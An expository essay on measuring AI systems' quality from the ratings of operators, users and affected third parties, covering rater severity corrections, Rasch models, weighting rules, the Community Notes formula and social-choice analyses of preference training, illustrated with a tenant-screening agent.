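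The two studies are compatible. A peer's comment can improve a story that every agent can read, but approving eight parts separately doesn't show that they work together. Suppose the landlord uses one agent to read documents, another to calculate income and a third to write letters. Each may approve the others' work while nobody checks how a foreign credit record is handled from the file to the rejection. The landlord should give one agent or person that job and the authority to stop the letter.

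### Letting a model speak for absent groups

Affected third parties are hard to reach, so an operator may be tempted to have a model answer for them. For example, the landlord could tell the agent to imagine being a rejected applicant and then score its own letter.

When supervisors' ratings are hard to collect, workplace researchers sometimes use a similar shortcut and ask employees how they think their supervisor would rate them. They hope the guesses will resemble the supervisor's ratings more than ordinary self-ratings do. Cho, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Too good to be true?*, pooled the evidence and concluded that the guesses are generally not a viable substitute. They worked especially badly for citizenship (helpful conduct beyond the job's formal tasks), in collectivist cultures, and when all of a study's data came from the same source. Employees who imagine their supervisor's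 view still lack the supervisor's knowledge, though their guesses may be a little closer to the supervisor's ratings than self-ratings are.

The landlord's plan has the same weakness, since one agent would supply the letter, its own rating and the applicant's rating. Playing a role also doesn't remove the model's familiarity with its own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told several models to adopt the same persona, such as a pirate or a scientist. Each model still predicted the next words more confidently after text it had written than after text by other models in that persona. This suggests that an agent playing an applicant would still find its own letters easier to predict than those by other models, though the experiment did not measure ratings.

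Models also liked product descriptions that people didn't, which is another warning, although nobody had asked those models to imitate a shopper. Johnson and colleagues found limitations even when a model had scoring guides based on a community's own explanations, and a model given only the word "applicant" has less information than that.

The landlord can test a simulation before relying on it. Suppose two panels of real applicants score the same 50 letters, and the panels' average scores correlate at .80. If the simulated applicants' average scores correlate with the real applicants' at only .45, the simulation fails to capture much of what applicants notice. Adding more simulated applicants won't help, because copies of one model share its mistakes. The landlord should also check the correlation separately for groups such as applicants with foreign credit records, since a simulation can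 match applicants' scores on average but not the scores of those groups.

A simulated applicant can still suggest objections that the landlord hasn't considered, for example that the letter doesn't explain how to correct a mistake in the file. The landlord can then ask real applicants whether they had that problem.

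## Adjusting for generous and severe raters

When real users and outside reviewers score an AI system, some of them give higher scores than others for the same work. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the system + generosity of the group + generosity of the individual + error

A severe group or person has negative generosity. The model assumes that generosity stays the same whichever system people rate, and it includes generosity from any cause, from fear of the boss to a different standard.

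Suppose two AI assistants are equally good. Users would give either of them 4.3 out of 5 on average, and outside reviewers would give either of them 3.5. Nine users and one reviewer rate the first assistant, while one user and nine reviewers rate the second. Ignoring individual differences and error, their averages are:

first assistant: (9 × 4.3 + 1 × 3.5) ÷ 10 = 4.22

second assistant: (1 × 4.3 + 9 × 3.5) ÷ 10 = 3.58

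The gap of 0.64 comes entirely from the mix of raters, and it would be just as large with 9,000 users and 1,000 reviewers.

The company can avoid the problem by averaging each group's scores first and then combining the groups with the same weights for both assistants. With equal weights, both get 3.9. If users have a weight of w and reviewers have the rest,

combined score = quality + w × users' generosity + (1 − w) × reviewers' generosity

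The last two terms are the same for every assistant, so they shift all the scores by the same amount and don't change the ranking. This is true for any weights and any number of groups, as long as every group rates every system. A company that only wants to rank its systems may therefore not need to correct for group generosity. It still needs a correction if some groups are missing for some systems, or if it compares the scores with a fixed standard, such as a minimum of 4.0 for a launch.

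Individual generosity can distort the comparison in this example, because only one reviewer rated the first assistant, and that person may be unusually severe. Having the same people rate everything removes this problem. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but all four scored all 148 submissions, so their constant differences in severity didn't affect comparisons between teams. The raters still disagreed about which teams were better, with correlations of only .35 to .55, and adjusting for severity doesn't resolve that disagreement.

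### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

A change of raters can also distort a single system's record over time. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026, though the third scored only part of one batch. The first worked alone until May 21, when the second joined and took on about half of each later batch. In those batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

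The agent's raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusting for who scored each interview raised the estimated gain to 0.102 a month. The first reviewer's scores, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is independent evidence that the agent improved. But some of the gain may have come from changes in who applied for jobs, and the adjusted scores would also have risen if both reviewers had gradually relaxed their standards.

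The second reviewer's scores would have needed different corrections for different qualities on the form. This reviewer scored the agent 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first did on delays, but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation, and was less likely to report a critical failure. The two agreed well on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, but less well on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

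### Centering and standardizing

The simplest correction is centering, which means subtracting a group's average across all systems from each of its scores. Standardizing goes a step further and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a landlord's clerks and applicants rate three AI screening agents:

| Agent | Clerks | Applicants | Plain average | Average after centering | Average after standardizing |
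| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | +0.1 | 0 |

Centering preserves the order because both groups rated all three agents. Standardizing produces a tie because the applicants' scores vary twice as much as the clerks', so dividing by the standard deviation halves their influence relative to the clerks'. That is sensible if applicants use more of the scale, but not if the agents really differ more in how they treat applicants than in how they serve clerks.

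Both methods require each group to rate the same systems, or at least a random sample of them. If the clerks rated only the two best agents while applicants rated all three, centering would subtract some of those agents' quality from the clerks' scores as if it were generosity. Standardizing also requires enough systems to estimate the spread of scores, and three are too few.

A company can center each rater's scores in the same way. A rater who gives three systems 4, 4 and 5 and another who gives them 2, 2 and 3 have identical scores after centering. Every rater must judge several systems, similar in quality to those the other raters judge, because someone who happened to see three bad ones would look severe.

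### Raters who judge only one system

If a person rates only one system, centering their score always gives zero. No other method can separate generosity from honest opinion in this case using the scores alone. Suppose one user gives assistant A a 5 and another gives assistant B a 3. Assistant A may be two points better, or the assistants may be equally good, with the first user a point too generous and the second a point too severe.

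Workplace reviews often have this problem because a manager's direct reports may rate only that manager. Jackson and colleagues call a design "crossed" if the same raters score everyone and "nested" if different raters score each person. Most real reviews mix the two, a design they call "ill-structured". User feedback on AI systems is close to a nested design, since many people use and rate only one assistant.

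If a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to different assistants, differences in generosity will nearly average out, although the company still can't tell which users are generous. But people usually choose their own assistants, and early adopters may be enthusiasts who would rate anything new highly.

Otherwise, some raters have to judge the same work. Suppose reviewer X gives agent 1 an average of 4.4, and reviewer Y gives agent 2 an average of 3.9. Both reviewers also score the same 20 letters, and X averages 4.5 on them while Y averages 3.8, so Y is 0.7 points more severe. Agent 2's score on X's scale is 3.9 + 0.7 = 4.6, so agent 2 now leads agent 1 by 0.2 points.

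That lead depends on how accurately the shared letters measure the difference between the reviewers' scores. If the difference varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, its average over 20 letters has a standard error of about 0.18, almost as large as the lead. With 200 shared letters, the standard error would be about 0.06.

Two raters can be compared even if they haven't scored any of the same work. If X and Y score some of the same letters, and Y and Z score others together, the landlord can compare X with Z through Y, though errors add up along the chain. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. They advise the same for AI judges and treat each new version of a judge as a new rater.

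### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats scores as if they could rise without limit, but a rater who would like to give a 6 on a five-point scale can only give a 5. The step from 4 to 5 may also be harder to earn than the step from 3 to 4. The many-facet Rasch model, which education researchers use to grade essays, allows for both by predicting the chance of each score:

ln(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

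Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the terms on the right are:

- **Quality** is how good the work is, such as one letter from the landlord's agent.
- **Difficulty** is how hard it is to score well on the question. Few letters may do well on "explains how to appeal", for example.
- **Severity** is how strict the rater is.
- **Threshold** is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k.

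Suppose a letter has a quality of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is zero. For a clerk with a severity of zero, the right-hand side is 1, which makes a 4 about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If the clerk gives one of those two scores, there is a 73% chance that it is a 4. For a stricter clerk with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is zero, and the chance falls to 50%. The computer works in the opposite direction, starting with the scores people gave and searching for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best explain them.

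Like the simpler corrections, the model needs raters who judge some of the same work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters for each piece of work, with enough overlap to link all the raters. Their version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can also detect raters who avoid both ends of the scale.

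The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity is the same toward everyone and stays constant from the first rating to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions both assumptions. In the job interview data, the gap between the two main reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches. A constant correction is good enough for tracking a trend over several months but less reliable for judging a single batch.

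### What the corrections changed in ratings of AI

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on news summaries. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 different methods, most of them AI models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. By raw averages, T5 was the best AI model, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries. After the correction for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of them had received many of its scores from severe raters.

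The ranking changed a lot, but there is only weak evidence that raters' severity caused the change. A version of the analysis with no terms for raters had already moved one of the two models from third place to second. The researchers also analyzed each of the 19 methods separately, because they couldn't estimate a single statistical model with a term for the method. Separate analyses don't automatically put the methods on a common scale, so some of the change may come from the analysis itself. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

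Severity can also affect rankings when the raters are AI models. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, used three AI judges. Its uncorrected ranking left out judges from the same family as the model under test, presumably to avoid self-preference. But this gave different models different mixes of judges, the same problem as with the two assistants. In English, correcting for severity moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to second or third and put GPT-5.5 first. The judges' severity differed by up to 0.95 points in English but only 0.61 in Chinese, where the correction did not change which model came first.

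Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, report the largest effect of adjusting for severity. They asked crowd workers to judge 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five workers rated each conversation. When the analysis ignored who had given each rating, the reliability of the average rating was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities on the form. When it accounted for each rater's severity, reliability was between .41 and .69. They conclude that differences in severity had hidden real agreement among the raters.

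The contrast between the two analyses is suspiciously sharp, though. The formula for the second still counts differences in raters' severity as noise, so the results should be similar, as they were for the remaining quality, transparency (.60 in both). The 17 zeros may come from a problem in fitting the first model.

A single severity score can also hide that a rater is severe only on certain questions or cases. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments using a hate speech questionnaire. The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of .92), but set a much higher bar for agreeing that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that when ratings don't fit the Rasch model, researchers should treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the questions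 or the quality being measured, instead of adjusting the model until it fits. For example, if applicants are severe only toward letters about foreign credit records, the landlord should read those letters before correcting the applicants' scores.

### Paired comparisons

A company can also avoid the problem by asking raters which of two systems is better. If a rater adds the same amount to every score, the amount cancels:

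(quality of A + generosity) − (quality of B + generosity) = quality of A − quality of B

Each comparison requires the same rater to see both systems being compared, and a chain of comparisons has to connect all the systems in the ranking. A chatbot can easily show a user two replies, but a rejected applicant receives only one letter, so the landlord would have to show the applicant a second letter from the other system.

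*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested paired comparisons with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, an AI model was instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate versions. The lawyers compared versions in pairs on some tasks and scored each version against a detailed checklist on others. They chose the version meant to be better in 66.9% of the paired comparisons, but their checklist scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a checklist took 4.7.

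Each lawyer who used the checklist on a task scored all three versions, so a constant tendency to score high or low affected them equally, and canceling it out can't explain this advantage. Length probably explains much of it. The better versions tended to be longer, and when returning lawyers compared pairs in which the better version was shorter, about two thirds of the preference for better work appeared to be associated with length. That may not be a bias, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be long. But if raters favor length for its own sake, paired comparisons won't remove that preference, because it helps only the longer option.

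Comparisons also reveal less about why one version is better. A checklist can show that a letter omitted the reason for a decision, while a choice between two letters shows only which one the rater preferred.

### Training raters before they score

Training tries to make raters apply the same standard, while the other remedies correct scores or avoid them. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer explains each quality on the form and gives examples of good, average and poor behavior. The raters then score a practice case, such as a video of a manager meeting an employee, and discuss their scores. Finally, the trainer explains what scores experts gave and why. A session can take less than an hour. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and found that this training improves accuracy.

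Training doesn't require raters to judge several systems, so it can help even when each rates only one. But it requires practice cases with agreed scores, so experts must agree on what good work looks like. Studies usually measure accuracy by comparing raters' scores with experts' scores, so they can't show whether the experts' standard is right. Training is also unlikely to help when a clerk knows that a letter deserves a 3 but gives it a 4 to please the landlord.

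Rater training suits hired reviewers of AI systems better than users or affected third parties. A company can't train millions of users, and it may not want to. If the landlord taught applicants that a letter is clear whenever it names the income rule, their scores would be closer to the clerks'. But the landlord would no longer find out that applicants can't tell from such a letter how to correct a mistake.

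### The Latent Approximation Method

In ordinary workplace reviews, where most groups rate every manager, complicated corrections may add little to plain averages. Furr and colleagues tested one such correction, the Latent Approximation Method, on data covering 16,669 leaders and their 144,811 raters. The method first subtracts the usual average for each question and group from the scores. It then combines the results, using weights from a statistical model, into six scores for each leader. One score represents the view that everyone shares, and another represents what other people see but the leader doesn't. The other four represent the distinct views of the leader, the boss, the peers and the direct reports. For example, the score for the direct reports' distinct view rises when they rate the leader highly and falls when others do.

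The scores for the four distinct views were very close to plain averages of the same groups' ratings, with correlations of .86 to .95. Plain averages of decisiveness ratings explained 41% of the variation in leaders' rated performance, and the new scores explained 43%. For leaders whose data Furr and colleagues hadn't used to develop the weights, the figures were 40% and 42%. Across four leadership qualities and two outcomes, the gain was 1 to 6 percentage points. The researchers also looked at individual leaders for differences that a coach could use, found none, and concluded that the method has "little applied advantage".

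Even these small gains may not reflect better accuracy, because the bosses, peers and direct reports who rated the leaders also supplied the performance ratings. But the study couldn't have shown much benefit from correcting for generous groups. Every leader in the main analysis had ratings from all four groups, so a group that was equally generous to everyone could not affect comparisons between leaders. The method also starts from each group's average and does not adjust for severe raters within a group. The result is a good reason to use plain averages when reviews are complete, but not when one assistant has mostly user ratings and another has mostly reviewer ratings.

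### Low scores that reflect real harm

The most serious danger in all these corrections is that they can treat harm as severity. Suppose three screening agents all misread foreign credit records. Applicants with such records score the agents low, and other applicants score them high:

| Agent | Applicants with foreign records | Other applicants | Both groups after centering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
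| A | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| B | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| C | 2.4 | 4.4 | +0.2 |

After centering, the two groups' scores are identical. Agent C looks better than average to everyone, although applicants with foreign records gave it only 2.4 out of 5.

The more advanced methods don't solve this problem. A Rasch model would classify the applicants with foreign records as severe raters. Because they score every agent lower by about the same amount, the model would fit the data well, and checking for poor fit wouldn't reveal the harm. In a paired comparison, these applicants could say only that agent C is better than agent A. The harm lowers all three agents' scores equally, so it is visible only in the level of the scores, and even an uncorrected ranking would miss it. The landlord should therefore keep each group's original average next to any corrected score.

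A low average still doesn't prove harm, since some groups are severe raters. To check whether a group is severe, the landlord could also have it rate letters without the suspected fault. An experienced person could read 20 foreign credit records correctly and write the letters, and the landlord could mix these, unlabeled, with the agents' letters. If applicants with foreign records gave the person's letters 4.2 and the agents' letters 2.2, they would not be severe raters, and the landlord should fix the agents instead of correcting the scores.

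If the applicants gave all the letters about 2.2, severity would be a more likely explanation, but the person's letters might share some other fault with the agents'. For example, both might apply an income rule that counts only earnings in the United States. The landlord would have to ask the applicants what they objected to before subtracting anything from their scores.

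## Rules for combining the groups' scores

Suppose a software firm has three versions of its tenant-screening agent and can release only one. Ten landlords, 980 leasing clerks and 10 rejected applicants rate every version from 1 to 5. These are the groups' average scores:

| Version | Landlords (operators) | Clerks (users) | Applicants (third parties) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
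| B | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Landlords and clerks put the versions in the same order, and applicants reverse it. The firm could combine the scores in several reasonable ways, and each version wins under at least one of them:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average all 1,000 raters | 4.76 | 4.19 | 3.70 | A |
| Average the three groups equally | 3.60 | 3.87 | 3.67 | B |
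| Compare the least satisfied group's scores | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | C |
| Add up Borda points from each group | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Require 3.0 from every group, then take the clerks' favorite | Excluded | 4.2 | 3.7 | B |
| Compare the least satisfied group's scores after centering | −1.37 | −0.03 | −0.53 | B |

Under the Borda rule, each group gives 2 points to its favorite of the three versions, 1 to its second choice and none to its last. Centering subtracts a group's average score across the versions from each of its scores.

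### What each rule assumes about the groups' scales

Averaging all the raters gives each group influence in proportion to its size. If all ten applicants had given version A the lowest possible score, its average would have fallen only from 4.764 to 4.759. Weighting the groups equally removes the effect of size. Both methods assume that a point is worth the same to everyone, so that a one-point gain for a landlord makes up for a one-point loss for an applicant. If one group scores every version higher by the same amount, the order of the versions doesn't change, so a 4 from one group needn't mean the same as a 4 from another.

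The least-satisfied-group rule makes the opposite assumption. It compares the levels of the groups' scores, so a 3.4 from applicants counts as worse than a 3.6 from landlords, but it never weighs one group's gain against another's loss. If applicants are just 0.3 points more severe than landlords, B's lowest corrected score is 3.7 and C's is still 3.6, so B should win. Centering makes a much larger correction by treating the whole difference between the groups' averages as severity. This also favors B but can hide real harm to applicants.

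This rule also depends on the lowest group average, which often comes from the group with the fewest raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.32, so the difference of 0.2 between B's and C's lowest scores could easily be due to chance.

Borda points use only the order of each group's scores, so they require no comparison between the groups' scales. But they also don't reflect how strongly a group objects. Version A would still get 4 points if applicants had given it 3.3 instead of 1.5.

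A minimum score needs to represent a standard that people can defend, such as "applicants can usually tell why the agent rejected them". The firm can set a different minimum for each group, so it doesn't have to compare the groups' scales, but the result depends heavily on the minimums it chooses. If every group has the same minimum and it is 1.5 or lower, every version passes and A wins because the clerks prefer it. B wins if the minimum is between 1.5 and 3.4, and only C passes if it is between 3.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, no version passes, so the firm can't release any of them.

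### Nominal and effective weight

Equal weights in a formula don't guarantee equal influence. The weight written into the formula is the **nominal weight**. The **effective weight** is the share of the variation in the final score that a group in fact produces:

effective weight = covariance of (nominal weight × group's score) with the final score ÷ variance of the final score

The covariance of two sets of scores is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the groups' scores are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the numerator is the group's squared nominal weight times the variance of its scores.

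Suppose the firm tests many versions and gives each group a weight of one third. Across the versions, the landlords' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the clerks' 0.3 and the applicants' 1.2, and the groups' scores are uncorrelated. The variances are 0.16, 0.09 and 1.44, which add up to 1.69. The landlords' scores therefore account for about 9% of the variation in the final score, the clerks' 5% and the applicants' 85%. The ranking will follow the applicants' scores closely even though the weights are equal.

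Official ratings have the same problem. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) examines how Colorado rates its schools. For elementary and middle schools, the state gives 60% of the weight to students' progress and 40% to their achievement, because achievement depends more on things outside a school's control. But achievement scores vary more between schools than progress scores do (standard deviations of 22.4 and 16.2 points), and the two correlate at .52. By the formula above, progress has an effective weight of only about 53%.

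Correlations between components affect how much each one influences the total score, even when all the components vary equally. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who standardizes professors' scores for publications, teaching and administrative work, then weights them equally. If teaching and administration correlate at .7 and neither is correlated with publications, teaching and administration each have an effective weight of about 39%, and publications about 23%. Similarly, landlords and clerks who want the same things from an agent would outweigh applicants.

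Other definitions of influence give different numbers. Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much less the final score would vary if one component were held fixed. By that measure, publications count only about a third as much as teaching. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's own contribution can be defined unambiguously only if the components are uncorrelated.

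Effective weights can be negative. For the three versions in the table, equal nominal weights produce effective weights of −33% for landlords, −38% for clerks and 171% for applicants. The final scores rank B first, C second and A last, although landlords and clerks both prefer A, then B, then C. Paruolo and colleagues' main objection to the measure is that a negative number can't be a share of anything. The negative weights are still a useful sign that the final ranking conflicts with what two of the groups reported.

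The firm could equalize the groups' influence by giving less weight to groups whose scores vary more. With the standard deviations above and no correlation, weights of 37.5% for landlords, 50% for clerks and 12.5% for applicants would make each group account for a third of the variation in the combined score. Version A would then score 4.28, B 4.03 and C 3.66. The firm would release A, which applicants scored 1.5, because the wide variation in applicants' scores reduced their weight. If their scores vary because the versions treat applicants very differently, applicants deserve the larger influence they would have without this adjustment.

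Large differences in a group's scores can also be strategic. If the clerks learned that the firm averages the groups equally, they could exaggerate their existing preference for A by giving it a 5 and the others a 1. A would then beat B by 3.67 to 2.80. The firm should find out why a group's scores vary before equalizing anything.

There may be no set of nominal weights that gives each component its intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues analyzed six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, the components were so closely correlated that no set of nonnegative weights could give them the importance the index's developers had announced.

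### Weighting by reliability or by an outside result

Another approach is to give more weight to groups whose averages contain less noise. If all the groups are measuring the same thing, the most precise combination weights each average by 1 divided by its error variance. If individual scores also vary equally within each group, the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters, so the weights are 1% for landlords, 98% for clerks and 1% for applicants. This is the same as averaging all 1,000 raters' scores, so version A wins again. Pooling everyone is therefore the best rule if the groups have no views of their own and differ only by chance.

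If the groups have their own views, scores from a thousand clerks can show the clerks' view precisely without bringing it any closer to the applicants'. Suppose each group's view varies around a common one with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Adding the two kinds of variance changes the weights to about 41% for clerks and 29% for each of the other groups. Version B then wins by 3.91 to A's 3.74. The choice of version therefore depends on how far we assume the groups' true views differ, and the precision of the clerks' average doesn't help to settle that. Weighting by reliability also gives extra weight to any mistake that all the clerks share, such as a preference for short letters.

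The firm could instead choose the weights that best predict an outside result, such as the number of errors that an auditor finds. With only three versions and three groups, it could find weights that match almost any result perfectly, so it would need scores for many versions or letters to learn anything. It would also have to choose the result with care, because if it tries to predict how quickly apartments fill, applicants' scores may get almost no weight, however accurately they describe the agent's mistakes.

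Even with enough data, calculated weights may improve little on equal ones. Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, and that standardizing those facts and adding them up often predicts nearly as well as a statistical model with estimated weights. In small samples the simple sum can predict better, because the estimated weights partly fit chance patterns that don't recur.

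Different weights produce similar totals when the groups' scores agree. If two groups' standardized scores correlate at .5, a 70–30 weighting and a 50–50 weighting give final scores that correlate at .97. If the groups' scores correlate at −.5, the final scores correlate at only .82. Supervisors, peers and subordinates often see the same employee quite differently, but their ratings correlate positively. At a correlation of .3, which is typical for two such groups, the two weightings would still give final scores that correlate at .96. Groups with opposed interests in an AI system may not agree at all, and then the choice of weights can decide the outcome.

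### The Community Notes formula

The social network X has tried a different approach, which gives more credit to agreement between people who usually disagree. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Until February 2022, a note's status depended on the proportion of raters who found it helpful, so one political camp could push a note through by outnumbering the other. X then replaced this rule with a formula, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) writes as:

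predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The first three terms are an ordinary adjustment for generous and severe raters. The last term, which is new, multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. The program infers these viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without asking anyone about politics. If both viewpoints are positive or both are negative, their product is positive and the formula predicts a high rating. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after this part is removed, and X publishes the note only if its helpfulness is high enough.

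Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. All 80 raters in the first camp find note P helpful, and all 20 in the second do not, so its average is 0.80. Note Q averages 0.75 in both camps. A plain average would favor P. Assume that the overall average and the raters' leniency add up to 0.2. Then P's helpfulness and viewpoint must satisfy

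0.2 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1

0.2 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0

which gives a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Q has a helpfulness of 0.55 and a viewpoint of zero. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic test is a helpfulness above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Q passes both parts and P fails both.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Contributors' ratings of one another split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the change, with the score on this measure falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. As possible reasons, Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors had to build up a good rating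 record before they could write notes, and that finding a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources.

It is less clear that the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the formula from other changes at X, such as growth in the number of contributors. However, the same pattern appeared among people active in both periods, so new arrivals don't fully explain it.

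The formula's main drawback is that it leaves many notes undecided, more than the majority rule did. Earlier research cited by Bertani and colleagues found that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever showed one, and that notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

Other work has found weaknesses in the formula. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran X's public code on simulated ratings for which the right decisions were known, and concluded that biased or dishonest raters can distort its results. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) tested a two-stage method that weights raters differently. Its median error in predicting the next week's ratings was 28% smaller than the current formula's, though its average error was only 6% smaller. This comparison measured how well each method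 predicts ratings, not how well it judges whether notes are right. To avoid fitting noise, X describes each person's viewpoint with a single number, so the formula can represent only one line of disagreement at a time.

This formula needs many items to infer viewpoints, so a screening firm could apply it to letters that clerks and applicants had both rated, but not to three versions of an agent. It would find letters that satisfy both clerks and applicants, as well as groups that nobody had thought to define in advance. But it would be a bad way to handle complaints. If applicants notice that the agent misreads foreign credit records and clerks miss the error, only applicants will support the complaint. The formula would attribute that support to their viewpoint and give the complaint a low score even though it is true.

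### Conflicting preferences in AI training

Developers face the same choice of rule when they train a model on people's preferences, although the rule is often implicit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference model gives each reply one score, based on people's choices between replies. If people disagree, their conflicting preferences still have to be combined into that one score.

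Training a preference model on people's comparisons of AI replies combines their judgments much as the Borda rule would. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent proofs of this. If there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give any reply any score, it ranks replies by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which is a reply's Borda score. This tends to favor replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. Some developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, and training then ranks replies by how many of these votes they win.

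Adding near-copies of one option can change which option wins under Borda scoring. This matters for AI systems, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Suppose the screening firm adds two slightly worse variants of version B to the three original versions. Landlords and clerks now rank A first, then B, the two variants and C, while applicants rank C first, then B, the variants and A. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second and none for last, A gets 8 points and B gets 9. B overtakes A although no group has changed its ranking of the two. Procaccia and others have proved that standard preference training has the same problem. Their remedy gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but the developer must decide how to measure resemblance.

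Real preference models can't learn a separate score for each reply, because they have to score replies that nobody has compared. For a common simplified type of model, Ge and others proved that training can produce a model that ranks one reply above another even when everyone prefers the lower-ranked one. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

A more basic problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Suppose 60 people gain 0.1 from reply P compared with reply Q, and 40 people gain 0.9 from Q compared with P. P wins the vote by 60 to 40, but Q would make people better off by 0.3 on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can become. They define distortion as

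distortion = best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit under the trained model

in the worst case. Each person's benefit from a reply lies between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how consistently people choose what is better for them. When β is 2, a person who gains 1 from one reply and nothing from the other picks the better one 88% of the time. At 5, the figure is 99%.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

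β ÷ 2 × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.31 when β is 2 and 2.53 when it is 5. In the worst case, people therefore get about 76% or 39% of the benefit they could have had. Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently. Someone who sometimes picks the worse reply will do so more often when the difference is small, so the mistakes carry information about how strongly people feel.

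A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the same analysis, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, which is twice the limit when β is large. When the developer requires the trained model to stay close to an earlier version, as is usual, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

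A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is considerably more favorable to RLHF. Haghtalab worked on both papers. The later one shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the earlier model would write. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the model's own replies, but no training method can recover information that one comparison per person doesn't capture. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under fairly mild conditions, to identify the kinds of preferences in a population.

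None of these guarantees protects a small group. If each group had one vote on the three versions, Nash learning would choose A, because two of the three groups prefer it to either alternative. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group at once, including overlapping groups, by giving different people different replies. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

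The improvement depends on giving each person something different. An AI assistant can do that for its users because their accounts contain information about them, but a screening agent can't approve an application for the applicant and reject it for the landlord. When one decision affects several people who want different things, somebody has to decide whose preference to override.

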